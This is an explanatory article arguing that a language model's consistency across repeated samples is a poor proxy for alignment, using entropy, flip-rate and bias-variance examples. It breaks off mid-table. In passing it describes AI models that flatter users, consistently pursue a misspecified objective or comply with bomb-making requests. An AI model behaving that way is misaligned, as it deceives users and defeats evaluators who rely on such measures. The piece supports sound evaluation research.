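# Why behavioral consistency across samples is a poor proxy for alignment

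## What is measured when a model is asked the same question many times?

Consistency across samples is the degree to which a language model's repeated, independent answers to one prompt take the same position. Its opposite is dispersion. Researchers measure consistency to detect invented facts, to check how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, and, more recently, to ask whether a model has stable values at all. Some of this work assumes that a model that keeps giving the same answer is more trustworthy, or better aligned, than one whose answers vary. Judging that assumption requires knowing what causes dispersion and what the metrics count.

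### How a model produces an answer

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

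Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the model's operator can usually change. A second program, the decoder, draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system chooses among four next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

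| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column, but the model refuses the request less than once in a thousand samples at the lowest temperature and about once in thirteen at the highest. Some of the variation between samples in any experiment therefore comes from the temperature setting, and would shrink or grow if that setting changed.

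The model, the prompt and the decoder settings together fix a probability distribution over every answer the model could give. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. There are too many possible answers to write the distribution out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of only 20 tokens. Researchers can instead sample from the distribution. Asking the same question in 20 fresh conversations gives 20 independent samples, and the measures below are all estimates from samples like these.

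### Why answers differ even at temperature zero

The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at a temperature of 0. Software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw, but repeated answers often still differ slightly.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ.

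In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the model ran with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such routines.

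The noise matters most when the model is close to undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly changes a token's probability when that probability is near 0 or 1, but changes it significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought, so models that write out long reasoning before answering are more exposed.

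### What alignment means here

Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches a reference, which is a standard of right behavior set independently of the model's answers. The reference may be one correct answer or a rule, such as never helping to build a bomb. The misbehavior rate is the fraction of samples that violate the reference.

Repeated sampling shows how much a model's answers vary, but measuring their error also requires a reference to compare them with. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into bias, the consistent departure from the reference, and variance, the part that changes from sample to sample. It calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". For exam questions, the reference was the correct answer. The safety questions that models answered in free text had no such reference, so bias was not clearly defined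 and the paper reports only how much the answers varied.

A reference can also be a spread of acceptable answers. When a user asks for a coin toss, the right behavior over many samples is half heads and half tails, so a model that answers heads every time is consistent but wrong. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes two less obvious cases in which even a perfectly coherent model may vary. The question may be ambiguous, so that different samples settle on different readings, or the model may be indifferent between the options. The paper cites experiments that forced models to choose which nation's citizens to save, where the choice varied from sample to sample. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it in every comparison. Some of the original variation may have come only from forcing a choice on a model that had no preference.

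### Sorting answers by meaning

Counting disagreements requires deciding which answers disagree. The 8 texts that named Feynman's birthplace differently did not contradict the other 992, because Queens is part of New York City. A comparison of exact wording would still have scored them as different.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed the standard remedy, semantic entropy. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy, a measure of spread, across the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that either can be inferred from the other given the question. A smaller language model checks this for pairs of answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these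 as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty.

The original method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each text, which companies do not always reveal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a version that instead counts how many samples fall in each group, and this version performed about as well.

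Mutual entailment can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked when a television service launched and answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. Graham and colleagues use a looser rule that suits advice and values better. Their judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the question and all 20 answers together and sorts the answers into incompatible positions. Two answers are incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. "Don't drive, take a taxi" and "Don't drive, call a friend" do not entail each other, but one sensible adviser could give both.

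A consistency score depends partly on who or what sorts the answers. Graham and colleagues ran their judge three times on each set of answers, shuffling the order, and the passes agreed 92% of the time on whether a set held one position or several. The judge also sorted 87 artificial sets with known groupings without a mistake. But other studies give more reason for caution. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had judge models label responses to 876 harmful prompts as refusal, partial help or compliance. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with mixed labels was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under another. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, and found that existing automatic measures typically matched those ratings poorly.

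### Four measures on twenty answers

Suppose a user has had four beers in two hours, feels fine, and asks whether it is all right to drive home, a question adapted from Graham and colleagues' set. Of 20 sampled answers, 14 say no, 4 hedge and 2 say yes. If every answer is worded differently, the entropy over exact texts is $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, the maximum, whatever positions the answers take. Grouped by position, the answers have counts $n_k$ of 14, 4 and 2 out of $N = 20$, or shares $p_k = n_k/N$ of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

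**Modal share** is the fraction of samples in the most common category:

$$M = \frac{\max_k n_k}{N} = \frac{14}{20} = 0.70$$

Larsen's Safety Stability Index is this quantity calculated for the three refusal labels. It is easy to read but does not reflect how the remaining answers divide.

**Answer entropy** takes the whole division into account. It is the Shannon entropy of the shares, in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one:

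$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when all $N$ answers agree and reaches $\ln N$ when no two do. Semantic entropy uses the same formula but groups answers by meaning. The exponential $e^H$ converts entropy to an effective number of equally common positions, here about 2.2.

**Flip rate** describes a set of prompts. It is the share of prompts on which at least one sample falls in a different category from the rest:

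$$F = \frac{\text{number of prompts with more than one category}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

The drinking question counts as one flip. It would also count as one if 19 answers were no and one was yes, because the measure records whether any answers differed but not how many. The flip rate also rises with the number of samples. If a model gives a minority answer 5% of the time, the chance of seeing a flip is 23% with 5 samples and 64% with 20. Two flip rates are therefore comparable only if researchers sampled each question the same number of times. Even at temperature 0, Larsen found flips on 5% to 12% of prompts over five runs, depending on the model, and traced some of them to changes in the judge's label rather than in the model's answer.

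**Embedding variance** skips the sorting. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder model assigns to a text, ideally so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Writing $\phi(y_n)$ for the embedding of answer $y_n$ and $\bar z$ for the average of all $N$ embeddings, *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) defines dispersion as the mean squared distance from that average:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(y_n) - \bar z \rVert^2$$

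$V$ can be calculated by hand for an ideal encoder that gives all answers with the same position the same vector of length one, and sets different positions at right angles. The average vector is then (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its squared length is 0.54, and $V = 1 - 0.54 = 0.46$. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes a common alternative, which averages the distance over all pairs of answers. With cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors), this average is 0.48 here. For vectors of length one, it always ranks equal-sized sets of answers in the same order as $V$.

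Real encoders are far from ideal. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.924 under DeBERTa, which was not trained for sentence similarity, and 0.111 under an encoder that was. If the three positions on driving had a cosine of 0.924 to one another, the variance of the same 20 answers would drop from 0.46 to 0.035. The average cosine under DeBERTa also rose with length, from 0.904 when Liu and Shu cut the same comments to 10 words to 0.968 when they cut them to 150, so long answers can look more alike than short ones whatever they say.

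The table applies the four measures to several possible outcomes, using the ideal encoder for the last column.

| No / hedge / yes | Modal share | Answer entropy (nats) | Flip? | Embedding variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 19 / 0 / 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | yes | 0.095 |
| 14 / 6 / 0 | 0.70 | 0.61 | yes | 0.42 |
| 14 / 4 / 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | yes | 0.46 |
| 2 / 4 / 14 | 0.70 | 0.80 | yes | 0.46 |

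The last two rows are identical on every measure, but if the reference forbids telling this user to drive and allows hedging, their misbehavior rates are 10% and 70%. The measures don't reflect this difference because none of the four formulas includes the reference.

### Three things that go by the name of consistency

Everything above concerns repeats of a single prompt. Researchers also use "consistency" for two other properties, and a model can have one of the three without the others.

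One kind of consistency is agreement across rewordings or framings that should not change the right answer. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, generated five paraphrases for each of 10,000 moral questions and checked whether models followed the same moral rule in answering all of them. Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three framings each, for example neutrally, with the promise of a reward or with the threat of punishment. A model could answer no in all 20 samples when a user who has been drinking asks whether they can drive, but yes in all 20 once the user mentions being an experienced driver. Its answers to each prompt alone would score as perfectly consistent.

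The other kind of consistency is logical agreement between answers to different questions. A model that calls an act wrong should not also call it permissible (negational consistency), and one that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C (transitive consistency). Bonagiri and colleagues list these and other varieties from earlier work. Repeating one prompt cannot test any of them, since each involves at least two questions.

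Agreement between repeats is the main subject here, and "consistency" without further qualification refers to it.

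## Why would anyone take consistency as a sign of good values?

Researchers who read these measures as evidence about values have serious reasons, even though none of the measures so far includes a standard of right behavior. A model whose answers keep changing arguably has no values to assess. Dispersion has also proved useful for catching invented facts, and on many moral questions nobody has an answer key to check a model against.

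### A value has to be stable

Someone who condemns a lie on Monday and recommends the same lie on Tuesday, when nothing has changed, does not have a view about that lie. Bonagiri and colleagues apply this idea to language models, quoting the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, who wrote that without consistency "one's moral responses would be unpredictable and one's character unreliable". Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, go further. They argue that alignment becomes "a moving target" if a model cannot reproduce its own moral commitments, so coherence has to come first. Consistency also has practical value. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, point out that patients would distrust an AI radiologist that gave contradictory readings of the same X-ray, and that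 some safety rules require a model never to give a particular answer.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used repeated sampling to survey the moral views encoded in 28 language models. The survey used short scenarios with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. The other 680 were dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario came in six wordings (three templates, each with the two actions in both orders), and each model was sampled five or ten times per wording at temperature 1.

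For each wording $z$, the shares of samples that choose each action form a distribution $p_z$. Averaging over the six wordings gives $\bar p$, and the entropy of this average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z} H(p_z) + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z} \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The first part is the dispersion within a single wording. The second is the disagreement between wordings, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one distribution lies from another. Suppose each of two actions comes first in half the wordings, and a model always picks whichever comes first. It makes the same choice every time it is given the same wording, so the first part is zero. But its choices averaged across wordings are evenly split, so the total is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two actions. A model that picks either action with equal probability every time has the same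 total, all of it from the first part.

Most models chose the better action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the dilemmas, as Scherrer and colleagues had expected. Three of OpenAI's smallest models came close to the always-first pattern. They were certain of their answer to any one wording of a question, but changed it when the template or the order of the options changed. Seven models clearly favored one action even in the dilemmas, by about 80 to 20 on average.

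Some of the models' stable preferences were bad. In a few of the clear scenarios, at least 7 of the 28 models gave the worse action 75% or more of the probability, averaged over all six wordings. The worse actions included faking a foul in basketball, dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck, and taking a shortcut in a marathon.

Bonagiri and colleagues wanted a single score for moral consistency. They called it SaGE, for Semantic Graph Entropy, and computed it in five steps:

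1. A language model writes five paraphrases of a moral question, and a filter keeps those that use different words but preserve the meaning.
2. The model under test answers each paraphrase.
3. A language model states the "rule of thumb" behind each answer, a short judgment about what people should or should not do.
4. An encoder turns each rule into an embedding. The rules become the points of a graph, joined by lines whose lengths are the cosine distances between them.
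5. The entropy of the graph, scaled by the average distance, gives the score.

An early version of the work, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, has the clearest formula for the last step:

$$S = 1 - D\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_j d_{kj}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between rules $i$ and $j$, and $D$ is the average distance over all pairs. If all five rules are identical, $D$ is zero and the score is 1. If four are identical and the fifth lies at a distance of 0.5 from them, $D$ is 0.2, the entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.72. (The final paper rescales the entropy. It also has similarities where this formula has distances, apparently by mistake, since identical rules would then no longer score 1.)

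None of the 11 models scored above 0.681. These scores are less bad than they look, because even the paraphrased questions, which should all have meant the same thing, scored only 0.860.

No step compares the rules with a reference. Bonagiri and colleagues say they do not judge whether a rule is right, and they treat alignment with human values as a later problem. They also computed the consistency score on two benchmarks with known answers and found no correlation with accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the largest of five related models got 71% right and the smallest 31%, but the largest had a slightly lower consistency score (0.146 versus 0.164).

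Newer models seem more consistent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applies Scherrer and colleagues' entropy measure to four of them, with six repeats of each question, and finds them generally consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier model families each gave the same verdict on both versions in 9 or 10 of the 10 paraphrase pairs, though ten pairs are too few to estimate a precise rate.

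This steadiness has limits. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit. Small edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed when the same text was simply repeated. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. Repetition was somewhat informative, since the verdicts that varied between repeats were also the most likely to change with the framing. But in 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the small edits and changed with the point of view.

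Nokhiz and colleagues report a much more alarming figure, contradictions in up to 78% of answer pairs, but that maximum comes from 7 of 9 pairs, produced by three small models in one scenario. A mother with dementia asks for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One prompt presented the lie as a breach of a universal duty, and another presented telling the truth as rigid rule-following at the mother's expense. Llama 3.1 8B answered both times that it depends, and the researchers counted a contradiction because the two answers named different deciding factors. In the other three scenarios with duty-based prompts, the rates were 0%, 22% and 0%.

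### Invented answers tend to vary

The best evidence for consistency comes from research on hallucination, the tendency of models to state invented facts. Suppose a user asks for the birth year of a minor 19th-century painter. If the year appeared often enough in the training text, the model puts most of its probability on that year, and nearly every sample repeats it. If not, the model usually still gives a year but spreads its probability over many plausible ones, so the samples might be 1841, 1856 and 1838.

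Semantic entropy detects this difference because it groups answers by meaning. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses the same idea. As Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) summarize it in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, repeated samples should agree on a fact the model has learned, so disagreement suggests that an answer is made up. Neither method needs a database of true facts, so both are easy to set up and widely applicable.

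Consistency checks miss the errors that a model repeats. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it knows the right one. They first asked the model each trivia question six times, once with the top-scoring token at every step and five times at temperature 0.5, and kept the questions it always got right. Then they put a short story before each question. In one, a child wants help with the tricky parts of a big school project. In the other, a student named Bob is taking a hard test that he only needs to pass. If the model now got the answer wrong, ignorance was an unlikely explanation.

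The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for each measure where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, but 10% to 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

Many of these errors recurred across the two stories. Simhi and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used semantic entropy to measure its certainty. Of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under at least one story, about 17% did so under both, compared with 3% for errors picked at random. The researchers also tried to remove errors by discarding uncertain answers. Of the three filters they compared, the one that relied on the diversity of samples left the most errors.

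Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the exercise with 56 prompts that resemble ordinary use. Of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, 9% to 43% were certain. Under semantic entropy, the measure closest to consistency across samples, the share was 15% to 31% for three instruction-tuned models. Because these are shares of errors, they do not show how often a confident answer is wrong. The models were also open ones with 7 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Still, the results show that a model that consistently answers a plain question correctly can give a consistently wrong answer when the same question follows a story about homework, and repeatedly sampling only the second prompt would not reveal the problem.

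The method has another problem when it is applied to values instead of facts. Variation across samples exposes an invented birth year because a model that doesn't know the real one has many plausible years to choose from. A model that has learned a bad habit, such as flattering its users, isn't guessing, so its answers may not vary at all.

### When nobody has the answer key

People testing a model can look up the answers to medical questions, but not to moral ones such as whether to lie to a dying parent. Bonagiri and colleagues designed SaGE with this problem in mind. They cite a 2023 proposal by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr to check superhuman systems for contradictions, since people may be unable to judge those systems' answers.

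Caspar Oesterheld, in a blog post reposted on LessWrong, makes a similar case for philosophy. People disagree about whether insects are conscious, but they mostly agree that two equivalent versions of the question should get the same answer. Logic adds other constraints, such as that the probability of two claims both being true cannot exceed the probability of either one. Software can generate and score any number of such tests. Oesterheld hopes that training on them might make a model think more carefully in general.

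A contradiction is real evidence of error. If only one position on a question is acceptable and a model takes two, some of its answers are wrong, and an evaluator can know this without knowing which. The modal share $M$ even sets a minimum for the misbehavior rate $m$:

$$1 - M \le m \le 1$$

If only one position is right, the modal share (the share of samples that take the most common position) sets a minimum error rate. With a modal share of 0.70, at least 30% of the samples are wrong, and all of them may be. With a modal share of 1, the model may be right every time or wrong every time. If several positions are acceptable, the minimum no longer holds.

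A defender could argue that a careless model will contradict itself sooner or later, so one that passes thousands of varied checks is probably not careless. This is plausible and a good reason to run the checks, but the argument applies only to carelessness. A model with a coherent but bad outlook need not contradict itself more often than a model with good values, just as a person who always puts his own nation's interests above everyone else's need not contradict himself more often than an impartial person.

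### Are consistent models more often right?

Subjects with an answer key allow a direct test. Pinhanez and colleagues gave open models questions from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question, and MedQA, which has five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. They asked each question ten times and counted a model as consistent on it if at least nine answers were the same. The table shows a few of their results.

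| Model and temperature | Test | Average accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 0.3 | MMLU-Redux | 59.0% | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B, 1.0 | MMLU-Redux | 42.8% | 11% | 94% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B, 0.3 | MMLU-Redux | 48.5% | 74% | 55% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, 0.3 | MMLU-Redux | 70.0% | 99% | 71% |
| BioMistral 7B, 0.3 | MedQA | 37.1% | 75% | 34% |

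For Llama 3 8B, consistency was a useful sign that an answer was right. Its consistent answers were correct far more often than its answers overall, and the gap was wider at temperature 1, where a wrong answer is less likely to come up in nine of ten samples. Mixtral was consistent on almost every question, so its consistent answers were about as accurate as its answers overall. BioMistral, which has extra training on medical text, gave consistent answers to three quarters of the MedQA questions, but only a third of those answers were right.

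Comparing models by their consistency would also mislead, since DeepSeek's model was more consistent than Llama 3 8B at the same temperature but less accurate. More broadly, the Mixtral results suggest that as a model becomes more consistent, disagreement among its answers reveals a smaller share of its errors.

Oesterheld tested consistency across wordings on a harder task, rating how good a critique of an argument is. He prepared 398 reworded critiques and had models rate each version 20 to 40 times. For a critique and its rewrite, with average ratings $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, sample variances $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$, and $n$ ratings of each, he estimated the squared difference between the true averages as

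$$(\bar x - \bar y)^2 - \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2}{n}$$

The subtraction removes the difference expected from scatter alone, so a model with widely scattered ratings can still count as consistent if the averages match. Oesterheld then divided by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole data set, because otherwise a model could get a near-perfect score by giving everything the same rating.

Across 32 models, the less consistent ones also ranked critiques somewhat worse. The correlation was 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between models, and it fell to 0.19 with one extreme outlier included. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

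In a second experiment, which Oesterheld considers more important, he gave a single model many prompts and temperature settings. Choosing the settings that make a model most consistent is a crude approximation of training it to be consistent. The correlation between consistency and competence was 0.24 over 116 settings for GPT-5 nano and 0.03 over 105 for Claude Haiku 3. The two may well be correlated, but too weakly for one to serve as a proxy for the other.

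Mancoridis and Hitzig found a relationship in the opposite direction. They tested whether a model agrees with itself when it evaluates something it wrote. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. They ran 12 such tests on 10 models, covering 491 concepts, and compared the scores with how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection of physician-confirmed clinical errors.

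Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on MedQA. They estimated that a 0.1 increase in the consistency score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, is associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This result is striking but fragile. The link holds between models, but a model's consistency on a particular concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66), so the finding depends on differences among only ten models. The link also weakens substantially without one of the 12 tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it just wrote would do well on many of their tests, and it would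 also be likely to approve medical advice that lacks a safety warning.

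## Can a model be perfectly consistent and misaligned?

A model can be perfectly consistent and misaligned. A model that breaks a rule in every sample has an answer entropy of zero, and so does a model that never breaks it. This follows from the formulas alone, though experiments can show how often consistency and good behavior go together in practice. The same formulas give dispersion one legitimate use, which is to set a lower bound on how often a model misbehaves.

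### Swapping right and wrong

Suppose an evaluator sends two models the same request for bomb-making instructions 20 times. One model refuses 19 times and helps once. The other refuses once and helps 19 times. If the reference is that a model should always refuse, the misbehavior rates are 5% and 95%. But both models have one kind of answer with a share of 0.95 and another with a share of 0.05, so both have the same entropy:

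$$H = -0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 = 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199 \text{ nats}$$

Both also have a modal share of 0.95, and both count as a flip.

The match does not depend on these particular numbers. Entropy, modal share and flip rate depend only on how many answers fall in each group, so swapping the labels "refuse" and "help" leaves every score unchanged while turning a misbehavior rate of $q$ into $1-q$. A rule that uses only these scores, such as approving any model with an entropy below 0.2, has to treat the two models alike. With an ideal encoder, the swap leaves embedding variance unchanged too. A real encoder might give the two models different scores, for instance if refusals resemble one another more than helpful answers do, but the difference would come from the wording and not from which answer is right.

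Evaluators can't assume that a model's consistent answers are probably right. Llama 3 8B's usually were, as Pinhanez and colleagues found, but BioMistral's were mostly wrong, and it took an answer key to find that out. Once someone has checked enough of a model's consistent answers against a reference, consistency can help predict whether similar answers are right. Nobody can do that check on moral questions that have no agreed reference.

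Unanimous wrong answers are also common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers to a question agreed in meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. With five samples per question, the average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. A randomly chosen incorrect answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, scored 77% to 92% on the same measure.

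Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, gives a more general version of the argument. He compares a model's probabilities $p_M$ with those of a stronger model $p_O$, which serves as the reference. For each possible next token $x$, the disagreement is $\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$. Its average square splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \big[H(p_M, p_O) - H(p_M)\big]^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

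$H(p_M)$ is the model's entropy. $H(p_M, p_O)$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the model's choices are under the reference $p_O$. Calculating $H(p_M)$ requires only the model's probabilities, but the cross-entropy and the variance both require $p_O$. Replacing the reference changes the error but not the entropy.

Chakrabarti also found that semantic entropy can fall as errors accumulate. He checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models against the web. False claims that directly followed another false claim were nearly four times as common as those that began a run, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. He attributes this to the model treating its own invention as part of the text it has to continue, so that continuing fluently soon restores its confidence even though the premise is still false.

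### Bias and variance for a single rule

The distinction between bias and variance shows what the dispersion scores leave out. Take one prompt and one rule, and score each sample 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The reference asks for 0 every time. If the misbehavior rate is $q$, the average score is $q$. The average squared distance from 0 is also $q$, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. This error splits as follows:

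$$\underbrace{q}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{q^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The bias is the distance from the average score to the target, and the variance is the spread of the scores around that average.

| Misbehavior rate | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 5% |

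The models with rates of 5% and 95% have the same variance and differ only in bias. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) uses the classic picture of a dartboard, on which high bias and low variance look like a tight cluster of darts far from the bull's-eye. Measuring consistency shows how tight the cluster is, but not how far it is from the bull's-eye.

The last column shows what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence, which equals $1-q$ for a single rule. It can distinguish the two models because it divides by the error, and calculating the error requires a reference. The well-behaved model has highly incoherent errors because its rare violations depart from its usual behavior, while the badly behaved model has coherent errors.

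Statisticians have other ways to split a yes-or-no error. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos sets bias to 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and defines variance as the share of answers that differ from the most common one. He defined these terms for models trained on different data, but they also apply to repeated samples from one model. A misbehavior rate of 5% is then $0 + 0.05$, and a rate of 95% is $1 - 0.05$. Variance adds to the error when the most common answer is right and reduces it when that answer is wrong, so making a mostly wrong model more consistent makes it worse. With more than two possible answers, variance helps a mostly wrong model less, because only some of the differing answers are right. In *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, Kohavi and Wolpert used a split in which variance is never negative, as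 in the table above.

A model can have high bias and low variance even if its training works as designed. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's average behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Better training can shrink the variance and the first gap toward zero without reducing the second, leaving a model that consistently pursues the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers specify objectives badly, this second gap would dominate the errors of very capable models.

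### What dispersion can prove

When only one kind of answer is acceptable, good behavior implies consistency. A model that breaks the rule with probability $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, so if it breaks the rule at most 5% of the time, its variance is at most 0.0475. But consistency does not imply good behavior, because the model that breaks the rule 95% of the time also has a variance of 0.0475.

An observed variance $v$ still narrows down the misbehavior rate. Solving $q(1-q) = v$ gives two candidates:

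$$q = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4v}}{2}$$

If the variance is 0.1875, the rate is either 0.25 or 0.75. An evaluator who knows nothing else can conclude that the model breaks the rule at least a quarter of the time.

| Variance | Possible misbehavior rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% or 100% |
| 0.0475 | 5% or 95% |
| 0.1875 | 25% or 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% |

If each sample is classed as either aligned or misaligned, any variance below the maximum is compatible with two rates of misalignment, which move further apart as the variance falls. At maximum variance the rate must be 50%, so high variance is a real warning. At zero variance, the samples could be all aligned or all misaligned.

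For two kinds of answer, the lower candidate is the same minimum that one minus the modal share gives. The variance version is useful because it also works on averages. If the variance averages 0.1875 over many prompts, the misbehavior rate averages at least 25%, even if some prompts produce no scatter and others a lot. (The lower candidate rises faster and faster as $v$ grows, so spreading the variance unevenly can only raise the minimum.)

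This minimum, like the one from the modal share, holds only if exactly one side of the split is acceptable on each prompt, so it doesn't apply to coin tosses or other cases where a spread of answers is right. The evaluator must also group the answers by whether they are acceptable. If a model recommends a taxi in half its samples and a lift from a friend in the other half, the variance is 0.25 even though both answers are acceptable.

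*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) relies on the same asymmetry. Its examples include systems whose individual answers nobody can check at the time, such as those that evaluate chess positions or forecast events. One contradiction reveals an error, but proving that a system never contradicts itself is usually very hard, and even a proof would not show that its answers are right.

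### How to make a model more consistent and more often wrong

Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent without changing anything it has learned. Suppose a model picks between two one-token answers and errs 60% of the time at temperature 1. The odds of an error are $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Softmax sampling at temperature $T$ raises these odds to the power $1/T$. At temperature 0.5 they become $1.5^2 = 2.25$, so the error rate is $2.25/3.25$, or 69%. The table compares this model with one that errs 40% of the time at temperature 1.

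| Temperature | Errors, model that starts at 60% | Errors, model that starts at 40% | Entropy of either (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
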